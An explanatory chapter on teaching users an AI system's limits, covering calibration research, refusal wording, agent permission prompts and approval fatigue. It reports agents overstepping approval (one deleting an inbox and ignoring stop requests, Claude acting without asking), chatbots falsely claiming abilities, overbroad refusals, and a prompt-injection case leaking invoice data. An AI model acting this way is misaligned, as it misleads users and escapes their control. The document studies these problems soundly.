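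The module's requirements are hard to meet for an office assistant. A simulator could check whether the assistant can open a folder or attach a link, and the housing officer would understand a condition like "the folder is connected", so the module might be good at finding limits on access. But to learn when summaries go wrong, it would need to check whether a summary is accurate and fair, and no simple fact in a simulator settles this.

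### General-purpose language models

A chat assistant can receive almost any request. If its errors are scattered over thousands of small categories, even excellent lessons would help little. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, investigated whether this was why the MMLU lessons had failed. They judge whether a category is worth teaching by two measures:

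coverage = errors in the category ÷ all the model's errors

error ratio = errors in the category ÷ correct answers in the category.

In the earlier example of 100 inspection reports, the 30 handwritten ones contained 15 of the 20 errors. Their coverage is 75% (15/20) and their error ratio is 1 (15/15). The 70 typed reports have a coverage of 25% and an error ratio of about 0.08 (5/65). A lesson about handwriting is clearly worthwhile, but one about typed reports would mostly make the officer distrust good summaries.

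Stringham and colleagues searched 4,900 school mathematics problems, grouped by skill, for categories in which a model gets at least one in three wrong (an error ratio of at least 0.5). GPT-3.5-turbo had five such categories, which contained 37.6% of its errors. The stronger GPT-4o had only one, which contained 11.2%, so a user who learned that pattern perfectly would still meet most of GPT-4o's errors without warning. The problems may have had other patterns that the skill labels didn't capture, but the comparison suggests that a better model's mistakes can be more scattered, leaving users with fewer patterns to learn.

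Teachable patterns did exist for GPT-3.5-turbo on MMLU, so their absence can't explain why the lessons there failed. The problem may have been automatic discovery, and the participants in 2023 may have learned the wrong lessons as a result. The team measured how well several methods recovered the known patterns, on a scale from 1 for no match to 5 for a perfect match. Giving GPT-4o the wrong answers and asking what they had in common scored close to 4 in several tests. IntegrAI never scored above 3.25, and descriptions that scored 3 often omitted something important.

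Stringham's team also argues that final accuracy is a poor test of teaching, because a user can know that a model will fail without knowing the right answer. The team asked 20 people whether they would use AI for each of 20 MMLU questions, taught them the descriptions from the 2023 study, and asked about the same questions again. Eighteen of the 20 got better at anticipating the model's errors, and the average improvement was large (a standardised effect of 0.88).

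The study had no comparison group, so some of this may have come from seeing the questions twice. The participants were doctoral students in language technology and their friends, whom the team recruited after crowdworkers in a pilot misunderstood the task or didn't take it seriously. Results also varied greatly by subject. Correct predictions rose from 60% to 92% for elementary mathematics but fell from 64% to 12% for moral scenarios, apparently because people applied descriptions to questions they didn't fit. Users therefore need to recognise which questions a description covers, as well as learn the description itself.

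Errors that would be odd for a person, such as failing at an easy task, may not in themselves put users off more than other errors do. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 US adults a tool that drew diagrams from written prompts. Participants saw one, three or five errors in ten attempts, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. They then bid to use the tool on further tasks, with a 50-cent reward for success. Average bids fell from 27 cents after one error to 21 cents after five. They did not differ significantly between participants who saw errors on easy diagrams (23 cents) and those who saw errors on hard ones (25 cents).

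Anthis and colleagues suggest that people can accept an unhumanlike pattern if they can see it clearly, as they do with calculators. In both patterns they tested, the errors were always at one end of the range, so the experiment doesn't show how people would cope with scattered errors. We also can't tell from the average bids whether people learned which diagrams the tool could draw. The researchers recommend testing patterns that are harder to learn.

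Whether an AI system succeeds or fails in conversation can also depend on what the user types. Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, had 60 people rank items by their usefulness for survival, first alone and then with an AI assistant. Mistakes in people's own rankings carried over into the assistant's advice and made the final rankings worse. People then received training in writing prompts, either general or focused on *sycophancy*, the tendency of a model to agree with its user. Training made the assistant less likely to copy wrong rankings directly and improved its advice, but users' mistakes still carried over into it. A list of difficult topics would not have warned these users, because the quality of the answer to the same question could depend on what they had already told the assistant.

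A supplier can reduce the problem by focusing on one deployment. It could test the officer's assistant on a few hundred inspection reports and calculate the coverage and error ratio for handwriting, tables and photographs. This would help with errors linked to a recognisable feature of the report, but not with other errors.

For the rest, users need help judging the answer in front of them. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 308 people in which a language model's explanations made people rely more on its answers, whether the answers were right or wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when the model provided sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. With linked quotations, the officer could catch a wrong figure in a typed report even though no lesson had prepared her for it.

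## What a system says about its own abilities

An obvious way to find out what an assistant can do is to ask it. The housing officer might type "Can you keep this summary up to date?" or "How accurately do you read handwriting?", and she would probably get a fluent reply to either. A model's statements about its own abilities or behaviour are called *self-reports*. How much she should believe a self-report depends on where the model got the answer.

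When a system describes its own abilities, its answer may come from its training text. That text includes a great deal of writing about chatbots, most of it about other systems. The answer may therefore describe AI assistants in general quite well and still be wrong about the one in a user's office software.

It may also come from the instructions and tool list that the product gives the model before the conversation starts, which the user usually can't see. If the list has a function for opening files but none for scheduled runs, the model has enough information to tell the officer that her summary won't update.

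Finally, the model may have some real knowledge of its own competence, meaning that something inside it tracks which tasks it will get right. Answering the question about handwriting depends on this knowledge, because a tool list might include a function for reading scans but wouldn't normally include the function's error rate. The officer can't tell from the reply which source the model used, because a confident guess about assistants in general looks the same as a fact from the tool list.

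### Calibration and discrimination

Suppose a model gives itself an 80% chance of success on every task and succeeds on 60% of them. Its *calibration*, the match between its confidence and its actual rate of success, is off by

80% − 60% = 20 points.

It also has no *discrimination*, because its confidence doesn't distinguish the tasks it will succeed at from the tasks it will fail. Researchers often measure discrimination with AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the chance that the model was more confident about a randomly chosen task it succeeded at than about a randomly chosen task it failed, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

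The table compares three invented models that all succeed on 60% of tasks.

| Stated confidence | On tasks it will succeed at | On tasks it will fail | Average | Overconfidence | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 20 points | 0.5 |
| Always 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0 points | 0.5 |
| Varies with the task | 90% | 65% | 80% | 20 points | 1 |

The model that always states 60% is perfectly calibrated, but that figure doesn't help the officer decide which reports to check. She would find the model that varies its confidence far more useful, even though its confidence is 20 points too high on average, because after a week or two she could work out that anything below 90% needs checking.

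### Predicting success at coding tasks

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) measured both properties in models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. The newest models tested were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger ones.

In the first experiment, each model estimated its chance of solving each of 1,140 Python programming tasks, and separately tried to solve them. Every model was overconfident, but most were better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they solved from those they failed. Newer and more capable models were not generally better at this. Among the Claude models, however, the more capable ones were less overconfident and tended to distinguish the tasks better, though most of them still did so less well than several GPT and Llama models.

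The researchers had to switch off the models' hidden reasoning for this test, because otherwise a model could have solved the task before predicting whether it would succeed. The results therefore don't show how well a model would predict its success if it could reason first, and many people now use these systems with reasoning switched on.

The second experiment made failure costly. A model received nine job offers in a row, each for one programming task. It earned $1 if it accepted and succeeded, lost $1 if it accepted and failed, and got nothing if it declined. The researchers chose the tasks so that the model could do about half of them, and they left all its earlier offers and results in view. Its expected profit on one offer was therefore

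0.5 × (share it accepts of the tasks it can do) − 0.5 × (share it accepts of the tasks it can't do).

A model earns nothing on average if it accepts every offer or accepts any share of them at random. If it accepts 70% of the tasks it can do and 30% of those it can't, it earns an average of 20 cents per offer. With perfect self-knowledge, it would earn 50 cents.

After 512 runs of nine offers each, the models had learned very different amounts from their failures. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many offers as before and roughly broke even. Claude Sonnet 3.5 cut back to accepting about half, and its profits rose, but its discrimination did not improve and its stated confidence fell only a little. It seems to have had some useful information about its chances of success from the start, but to have acted on it only once it became more cautious.

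All the models remained overconfident, even when given a record of their own failures. Barkan and colleagues also found that the models' decisions were roughly rational given the chances of success they stated. This suggests that the models used these estimates in their decisions, and that the bad decisions came mainly from bad estimates.

The third experiment is closest to the way people use *agents*, AI systems that take actions with tools over several steps. Ten model configurations, five each from OpenAI and Anthropic, worked on 499 software problems from a benchmark called SWE-bench Verified, with up to 70 tool calls for each problem. After every call, the model estimated its chance of solving the problem. For most models, the estimates did not improve as the model gathered information about the problem, although the researchers had expected them to. All the Claude Sonnet models became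 more overconfident on average as they worked, and only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the test, became much less overconfident. Models that reasoned before answering did no better than the others, and some did worse.

The Sonnet models' discrimination, meaning their ability to tell problems they would solve from problems they would fail, rose at first and then fell below where it had started. They quickly became confident about the problems they would solve, then slowly became confident about the ones they would fail. A user who asks an agent "How is it going?" might therefore get a more informative answer early in the job than near the end. Several Sonnet models did improve when the researchers asked them to reflect on their finished work, a step that is easy to build into a product.

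Some of the measured overconfidence may come from faulty tests in the benchmark. An OpenAI audit in February 2026 examined 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems and found that at least 59.4% of them, or about 82, had tests that reject correct solutions. If those tests rejected a model's correct solution, the model's confidence in it would have counted as overconfidence. Faulty tests can't explain why confidence rose during the work, though, because the tests were the same at every step.

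### A good description of somebody else

Even if a model predicts better than chance which tasks it will get right, that doesn't prove it has any self-knowledge, because it may only be recognising tasks that are hard for any model. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) uses a test designed to separate these possibilities on three newer systems (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) and six smaller models.

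The researchers used nine existing evaluations, mostly of behaviour such as bias, lying under pressure and breaking rules while using tools. In the evaluation of sycophancy, for example, a model answers questions in various academic subjects, and a simulated user then objects to its correct answers. They recorded how often the model gave way in each subject, asked it to predict these rates, and calculated the correlation between its predictions and its behaviour, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means the predictions were no help.

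They then asked the same questions about "capable AI agents in general". If a model has knowledge of itself, its answers about itself should predict its behaviour better than its answers about AI agents in general do.

| Basis of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model describes itself, from an outline of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model describes itself, after seeing its own results in other situations | 0.19 |
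| A different model (Claude Sonnet 4) sees those same results | 0.28 |
| The model describes itself, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model describes AI agents in general, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.28 |
| Other models describe themselves, after seeing the exact test questions (average) | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour (average) | 0.53 |

The gap between 0.24 and 0.28 is well within the margin of error, so asking about AI in general worked about as well as asking the model about itself. Comparing the model with the 0.35 figure puts it at a slight disadvantage, because averaging several answers cancels out some of their individual mistakes. But a more direct comparison points the same way, with models' answers correlating at 0.27 with their own behaviour and at 0.25 with that of other models.

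Blandfort and Pawar conclude that models have a theory of how AI assistants behave, probably learned from text about assistants, but little knowledge specific to themselves. The three newest models showed no clear improvement at describing themselves from an outline. The estimated gain was 0.02, with a confidence interval from −0.12 to 0.17, so a modest improvement is still possible.

How much this matters to the housing officer depends on her question. Only one of the nine evaluations measured ability, by testing models on different academic subjects. Largely the same subjects were hard for all the models, and only about 4% of the reliable variation was specific to a model. Other models' results predicted a model's own results very well (0.83). A generic warning, such as "AI systems often misread handwriting", could therefore be quite accurate if handwriting is hard for all of them. But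 she can't learn from a generic description whether her folder is connected, because that varies by product.

Asking a model about itself did make its answers more flattering. In the evaluations where a high rate meant harmful behaviour, models predicted rates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for a generic agent. In the ability test, they predicted higher scores for themselves. The officer might do slightly better to ask "How often do AI assistants misread handwritten figures?" than "How often do you?" Nobody has tested this for handwriting, but in these evaluations the answers to the impersonal question were no less accurate and showed less of this bias.

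### Training a model to recognise its limits

Developers could try to train better self-knowledge into a model. Kale and Dhami (2025), in *KnowRL*, did this with two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The model invents tasks that it considers feasible or infeasible for itself. It then judges each task eight times, and the training rewards it for agreeing with itself:

reward = number of judgements that match the majority ÷ 8.

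A task scores 0.625 if the model calls it feasible five times out of eight, and 1 if all eight answers agree. The researchers filtered out some tasks, such as those that mentioned images or videos, because a text-only model could easily give consistent answers by inventing tasks it obviously couldn't do.

After 30 rounds, when progress had nearly stopped, Llama's consistency in judging tasks it had invented had risen from 33.6% to 43.0%, and Qwen's from 39.2% to 48.3%. Llama's gain is about nine percentage points, which Kale and Dhami describe as 28% relative to its starting point. On an outside set of answerable and unanswerable questions, scores rose by six or seven points.

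The reward doesn't check whether the model can do the task. A model that is always sure it can multiply large numbers, and always gets them wrong, gets the full reward. The published examples of "infeasible" tasks also mix different kinds of limits. Llama's example was to give the definitive cause of a mass extinction 250 million years ago, which nobody can do. Qwen's was to extract social security numbers and credit card details from customers' emails, which a model might well be able to do but should refuse. Neither example would help a user who wants to know which ordinary tasks the model gets wrong.

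Training on real results would address the first problem, but it creates another. When Blandfort and Pawar trained four models on records of their own behaviour, the models got better at predicting the kind of behaviour in the records. But the training also changed how the models behaved, so their new self-descriptions partly described how they had behaved before training. The improvement didn't carry over broadly to other kinds of behaviour or other ways of asking.

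A model can also score well on self-knowledge by underestimating its abilities. *AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had 18 models answer very difficult questions and then state whether they knew how to solve each one. The score is the share of questions on which this self-assessment matched the result. A model that gets 30 of 100 questions right would score 30% if it claimed to know how to solve all of them and 70% if it claimed to know how to solve none. Neither answer would distinguish the questions it can solve from those it can't. On the benchmark's two groups of self-knowledge tasks, most of the models, which date from 2025 or earlier, did markedly worse than people who took a shorter version of the tests. Developers who train for scores like this need to check that the model hasn't simply learned to say it can't solve questions, whether or not it can.

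### How users interpret a model's confidence

Even a model with good self-knowledge has to convey it in words. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers et al., 2025) compared the probability that models assigned to their answers with people's confidence in those answers after reading an explanation. The models included GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, which are now old. People tended to overestimate how accurate the answers were, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate.

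When the researchers reworded the explanations to match the model's internal confidence, people became better at judging which answers were right. So the models had useful information that their usual wording did not convey. This is consistent with the finding that self-descriptions are generic, because a model can have a usable probability for the answer it has just produced and still be bad at forecasting its behaviour across a whole class of situations. The officer may find "I'm unsure about this 7" beside a figure more useful than any general statement about handwriting.

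Wording matters too. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions, some with the help of a fictional AI search engine. First-person expressions of doubt, like the title's, made people less likely to agree with the system and improved the accuracy of their own answers. Impersonal versions, such as "It's not clear, but...", had a weaker effect. However, the confidence labels that Warren and colleagues later tested barely changed people's impressions.

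Even where expressions of doubt work, designers have a reason to keep them rare. If an assistant starts every reply with "I'm not sure, but", users can't tell which replies are more doubtful, just as they can't when a model assigns 80% confidence to every answer.

### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents that call for their models to be honest about their abilities and actions. Under the 2025 versions of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, the assistant should be forthright about its knowledge, confidence, capabilities and actions, including its mistakes. It should express uncertainty when this would affect what the user does. The *Model Spec* also ranks outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. A blank cell in the officer's table would therefore rank above a wrong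 number.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, asks Claude to be calibrated and to be honest about what it did and didn't do. If Claude declines some or all of a task, it should say so and not pass off a deliberately worse result as its best effort. Claude should also be willing to tell users what it can't help with so they can look elsewhere, though it doesn't always have to say why.

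These are statements of intent, and developers have to test whether models follow them. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported a test that removed the images from questions about charts. The older o3 model gave confident answers about the missing images 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5. This kind of test can show that a model claims to have seen something it wasn't given. It doesn't measure whether the model can predict how well it will read a chart that is there, which is the kind of self-knowledge that Barkan and colleagues found lacking.

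Chat logs document chatbots' false claims about their own abilities in real use, though so far only in extreme cases. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) collected 391,562 messages from 19 people who said, or whose families said, that using chatbots had harmed them psychologically. Where the researchers could identify the model, it was mostly GPT-4o. One of their 28 categories covers chatbots misrepresenting their capabilities, including by claiming limits they don't have. Examples include claiming access to private data and promising to keep information private.

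False claims about ability were among the seven kinds of message most strongly associated with a conversation continuing longer. Moore and colleagues worry that such claims keep people talking, but long conversations could also drift into fantasy and so produce more of these claims. The category includes claims about physical acts, and the codebook's example comes from a sexual roleplay, so part of the association may reflect romantic conversations more than mistaken beliefs about software. A language model applied the labels, and in a check across all categories, people agreed with 183 of the 299 labels it had given. The study is useful mainly for its definition of false capability claims, which other researchers could apply to ordinary users' conversations.

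### Cannot, lacks access, or will not

An honest refusal should include enough of the reason for the user to choose her next step, which the usual polite apology does not.

| Kind of limit | A more useful reply | What the officer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | "I often misread handwritten figures. I've marked the ones I'm unsure of." | Check the marked figures against the scan |
| Access | "I can't open this folder because nobody has connected it to me." | Ask the IT department to connect it |
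| Policy | "Your council has set me not to answer legal questions." | Ask the council's lawyer |

If the assistant says it is unable to do something that a policy forbids, a user may wait for a better version. If it says a policy forbids something when it only lacks access, as the assistant in WildChat once did, the user may never ask for that access.

Refusals matter much more to someone in distress. For *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) surveyed 53 people in the United States, 32 who used language models for mental health support and 21 who worked in mental health. They then interviewed 16 of them. Both groups wanted chatbots to explain their limits before refusing. One user wanted at least a brief explanation of what the system can and can't do, and suggested making people go through it. A professional compared this with her own duty to tell new patients when she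 would have to break confidentiality to keep them safe. Another wanted something like a medicine label, listing signs that the tool might be starting to do harm.

People who had no such warning could feel betrayed by a refusal. One user had come to think of ChatGPT as a friend and became angry and sad when it wouldn't discuss a subject. Another mentioned, without asking for advice, that alcohol made him more tired as he got older. The chatbot replied that it was "not able to give medical advice", which left him feeling that it was no longer on his side. The reply implied an inability, but the system had more likely applied a rule too broadly.

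Users preferred refusals that emphasised the system's limits over ones that implied the user had done something wrong. One user praised the companion app Replika for replying "Sorry, I'm still learning how to talk about this topic." This reply is kinder than an accusation, but it is misleading if the company has decided that the app should avoid the topic. A user who believes it might raise the topic again later, expecting the app to have learned.

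A refusal can be both kind and accurate. For example, "This app doesn't discuss medication with anyone, and there's nothing wrong with asking" gives the real reason without blaming anyone. The user who liked Replika's wording also said she preferred blunt refusals to gentle changes of subject, because at least she knew what was happening. This is some evidence in favor of clarity, but Tang and colleagues interviewed only six users and didn't compare different wordings.

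Companies have a reason to be vague about some policies, since explaining in detail what triggered a refusal could help someone get around it. But a reply can say that a limit is a policy without describing the trigger. Users will often find out anyway that the limit is a policy. After ChatGPT refused one participant, she took her question to Gemini, which gave her at least some guidance.

### Where the answer should come from

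A supplier that wants the officer to get a true answer has several options, and each one works for different limits.

The product can have the assistant answer questions about itself from the live tool list. When the officer asks whether her summary will update, the software looks up which functions and permissions are active, and the model puts the result into a sentence. This is the best way to make limits of access clear, because the product already has the facts. But the list has to reflect what actually works. If it includes "read folder" but nobody has connected her folder, the assistant may promise something it can't do.

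The same approach can cover abilities if the supplier also lets the assistant look up its test results. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a model able to search a record of its own behaviour could describe itself accurately without introspection. In their experiments, a different model made better use of such a record than the model the record described, so the useful information was in the record. For example, if the supplier has found that the assistant gets a figure wrong in half of its summaries of handwritten reports, the assistant can report that.

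Training a model to state its limits is the only one of these remedies that applies to tasks nobody has tested. It is also the least dependable so far, because models have been overconfident and their self-descriptions have reflected little about the particular model. It seems most promising for expressing doubt about a particular answer, where the model's internal probabilities are informative.

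The supplier can also show facts outside the chat, in a settings panel or a line beside the text box. The model doesn't write this text, so it can't misstate it. If the assistant claims to have just read a web page while the panel shows "Web search: off", the officer has a reason to doubt the claim. But a panel can't respond to her particular question, and she may not look at it.

No experiment has compared these options on the same users. The panel and the assistant's replies can both draw on the same live record of tools, permissions and test results, which makes them much less likely to contradict each other. The model then needs its own judgement only to flag the figures it is unsure of in the report the user has just opened.

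## Agents, permissions and updates

A user who is wrong about what a chat assistant can do usually gets one bad answer, which she can ignore, but an agent may spend her money or delete her files before she notices anything wrong. She needs to know what the agent can read, what it can change, which changes she can't undo, and what happens if she stops it halfway.

*Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* (Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues, 2024) lists twelve problems in communication between people and agents. Five are questions that the agent or its interface should answer for the user. Suppose the housing officer is at a conference when the airline moves her flight home to the next afternoon. She has a hearing at ten that morning, so she asks an agent to rebook her.

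| Question | When she needs the answer | A useful answer for this trip |
|---|---|---|
| What can the agent do? | Before she asks | It can read her email and calendar, and pay with the card saved in her airline account |
| What is it about to do? | Before a costly step | Pay £140 for a seat tonight and give up the old seat, which she can't get back |
| What is it doing now? | While it works | Comparing flights; it hasn't bought anything |
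| Were there any side effects? | Afterwards | It joined the airline's loyalty scheme to get a lower fare |
| Was the goal achieved? | Afterwards | The airline has confirmed a flight that lands at 22.40 tonight |

Bansal and colleagues also ask whether a user can interrupt an agent without side effects. The officer loses nothing if she presses Stop while the agent is comparing flights, but if she presses it after the agent has given up her old seat and before it has bought a new one, she has no flight home. A button labelled "Stop" doesn't show which case applies, but one labelled "Stop now and keep your original seat" would. A better-designed agent would secure the new seat before giving up the old one.

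Telling an agent "ask me before you pay" is less reliable than using a control that blocks payments. Yan (2026) recounts in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* how a safety researcher told an open-source agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and didn't stop when she told it to.

### What happened when people tried agents

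In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2026) compared what companies advertise with what newcomers can do. They sorted the advertised uses of 102 products sold as AI agents into three groups: operating other software for the user, creating things such as slides and apps, and providing research or advice. They then chose a task for each group. Participants planned a three-day holiday with flights and accommodation, made slides for a ten-minute talk, or worked out how to spend $2,000 on their own development.

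Shome and colleagues had 31 people attempt two tasks each, with 20 minutes per task, and describe their thoughts as they worked. Most participants used chatbots often, but none had used an agent before. They worked with Manus, a general-purpose agent, or OpenAI's Operator, which has since become part of ChatGPT. The researchers had picked tasks they knew the agents could do, and participants generally completed them, but the researchers still identified five barriers.

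- **Wrong mental models.** Participants didn't know what the agents could do or what they had to do themselves. Operator asked people to "Take Over" its browser to sign in to a website, and one thought it wanted them to make the slides: "I'm giving you a job, and you're throwing the job back at me."
- **Presumed trust.** The agents asked for access to accounts before they had earned any confidence. One participant also complained that the agent planned a trip without asking whether they wanted one bed or two.
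- **Different ways of working.** Some people wanted a say in every slide and others only wanted the result. Several asked for a way to pause or stop the agent.
- **Too much communication.** Long logs in uniform formatting buried the important steps.
- **Poor self-assessment.** The agents often failed to recognise that they were stuck. Operator would freeze without an error message when a website blocked it, and some participants blamed their own computers or themselves.

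Fourteen of the 31 participants ran into at least one operational error, such as a blocked website. But average scores on a standard usability questionnaire ranged from about 70 to 91 out of 100, depending on the task and the agent. Shome and colleagues think novelty may partly explain the high scores. A company that looked only at such scores could easily miss that its users didn't know why the agent had frozen.

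To improve self-assessment, they propose that agents show their confidence, detect repeated failures, and distinguish completed work from work that is blocked or uncertain. The officer would know what to do if the agent reported, "Blocked: the airline has sent a code to your phone." Models are bad at judging their own progress, so it might be better for the product to detect a stall from the log, for example when the agent has clicked the same button five times.

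They also want users to be able to edit a plan before the agent starts, and to pause it, stop it or return to an earlier point while it works. If the officer saw "give up old seat" above "find new seat", she could swap them. Returning to an earlier point can restore a file, but it can't always recover a cancelled seat. The study didn't test these proposals, and the two agents it used may have changed since.

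### What agents show when they ask

Agents tend to give the least information in the approval requests they make most often. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), the barest prompts contain only the question "Allow this action?", and most prompts show a raw command on a single line. The most informative prompts preview file changes or set out a plan, but products use these for less common kinds of approval.

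For *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026. The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4-Mini.

| Product | How users control access | What they might not expect |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | They set each permission to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked" | Under "Needs approval", Claude sometimes went ahead without asking, for example to create an email draft |
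| Claude Cowork, a desktop agent | They approve access, for example to a folder | They can't withdraw it within the app, and an old session keeps it when they reopen it |
| ChatGPT in chat mode | They approve every action that needs permission | They can't approve actions in advance |
| ChatGPT in agent mode | They get no permission settings for its remote browser | It opened Gmail freely, although chat mode needed permission |
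| Codex, OpenAI's coding agent | They approve actions, or turn on an automatic reviewer | The reviewer then covers every tool in the session |

When the researchers asked Claude why it hadn't requested approval for the draft, it claimed it had inferred permission from their prompt. A user who has chosen "Needs approval" would reasonably expect to make that decision herself. In Cowork, the officer might share a folder for one afternoon and assume that closing the session ends the access, but someone could reopen the session weeks later and still use the folder.

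Michael and Roesner could observe only what the products did, because the companies don't publish the code. The products also change quickly, so these findings may be out of date.

### Approving without reading

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (March 2026) describes a coding agent that by default asked for approval before every file change and command. People soon tire of this. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls it *approval fatigue* when users stop paying close attention to what they approve.

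Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Most of the requests are probably safe, so this rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Better evidence comes from a test in which people caught only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), according to a Hyrax company blog post about Anthropic's figures. They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automatic classifier blocked 89%. Anthropic was arguing for its own automatic reviewer, so an independent test would be more convincing.

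More encouragingly, the same post reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes. People may read more carefully when asked to approve a whole course of action, though they may also just disagree with plans more often.

Surveys suggest that many people know they don't read permission requests carefully. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 107 software practitioners about these requests. About 48% said they read them carefully, 34% skim them and 21% approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, which Salerno and colleagues think is an underestimate. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) describes a group of 16 agent users, of whom only three read prompts carefully and 13 used "Always Allow" just to make the prompts go away.

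Reading a permission prompt carefully doesn't help much if the prompt leaves out the consequences of approving it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had let the agent act without asking for approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it lets any code in the script run.

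People who don't work in software also approve many agent actions they didn't ask for. In August 2026, Yan had 113 of them in the United States supervise a simulated agent through a day of email and calendar tasks, an airport trip and evening tasks to wrap up the trip. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond the user's request, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages. The 34 participants who reviewed every action individually spent about eight seconds on each and allowed 40% of these seven. Thirty of them let the agent phone the airport to confirm the flight, and 12 let it read private messages.

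Yan expected that people might do better with rules they wrote themselves. Another group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four consequences: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions during the day. They approved two thirds of the requests that went too far. Overall, 60% of the unrequested actions went ahead, compared with 40% in the group without rules. Participants in every version felt highly in control.

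Some of these approvals may have been sensible, since a traveller might welcome a call to the airport. The study also put no real money or messages at risk, and Yan recruited extra people for the rule-writing group after random assignment had ended. Still, the study is a good reason to doubt that users are in control just because they say they feel in control.

### Showing what an approval will do

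An action can look harmless and still complete something the user has forbidden. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor "summary totals only". Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice data into a file called report.csv, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both allowed, so the request gives the user no reason to refuse.

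Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers each decide on 12 requests, half of them unsafe, using one of four kinds of prompt.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The details, the user's original restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
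| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated in words | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The advantage of the written consequence over the log was 7.9 percentage points after adjustment, but this is uncertain because the interval ran from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. Participants also judged only a dozen requests, half of them bad, which would keep most people alert. They might read the same prompt much less carefully after fifty safe requests.

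A prompt that takes half a minute to read is too slow to show at every step, so designers should save it for actions that are costly or hard to reverse. The officer should see "Pay £140 and give up tomorrow's seat. You can't undo this", with her original request above it. She doesn't need a prompt each time the agent opens a timetable.

Users need to be able to tell an agent what they are refusing. If a traveler denies an agent's request to pay for a rebooked trip, she might mean that the fare is too high or that she no longer wants to travel that night. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting users reject one action without ruling out the whole approach. Buttons labeled "Find something cheaper" and "Stop rebooking" would do this better than a single "Deny" button.

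### When an update makes the user worse off

Users who have learned where a system fails can lose that advantage when its maker improves it. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, imagine a doctor who has learned to trust a 95% accurate system about elderly patients. The developer replaces it with a 98% accurate one that makes its mistakes on elderly patients. The doctor still trusts it and may now make worse decisions for those patients.

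The officer could have the same problem with her 100 inspection reports. She checks the 30 handwritten ones because the old version of the assistant made most of its mistakes on those. A hypothetical update then makes the assistant much better at handwriting but worse at typed reports that contain tables.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in 30 handwritten reports | 15 | 3 |
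| Errors in 70 typed reports | 5 | 12 |
| Overall accuracy | 80% | 85% |
| Errors left after she checks the handwritten reports | 5 | 12 |

The assistant makes five fewer mistakes, but seven more get past her. If all 12 errors in typed reports are in 20 reports with tables, and she is told to check those instead, only three errors would get past her and she would have ten fewer reports to check.

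Bansal and colleagues propose a score for how well an update preserves what already worked:

compatibility = cases both versions get right ÷ cases the old version got right.

Suppose the old version of the assistant got 80 summaries right, and the new version gets 70 of those right. Its compatibility score is 70/80, or 0.875. A score of 1 would mean it had introduced no new errors.

An update can have a high compatibility score and still cause a serious problem. In the doctor's case, the new system is wrong about 2% of patients, so even if the old system was right about all of those patients, compatibility is at least 93/95, or about 0.98. But the new errors matter to the doctor because they fall on patients for whom she trusts the system. Developers therefore need to look at where new errors cluster, as well as how many there are.

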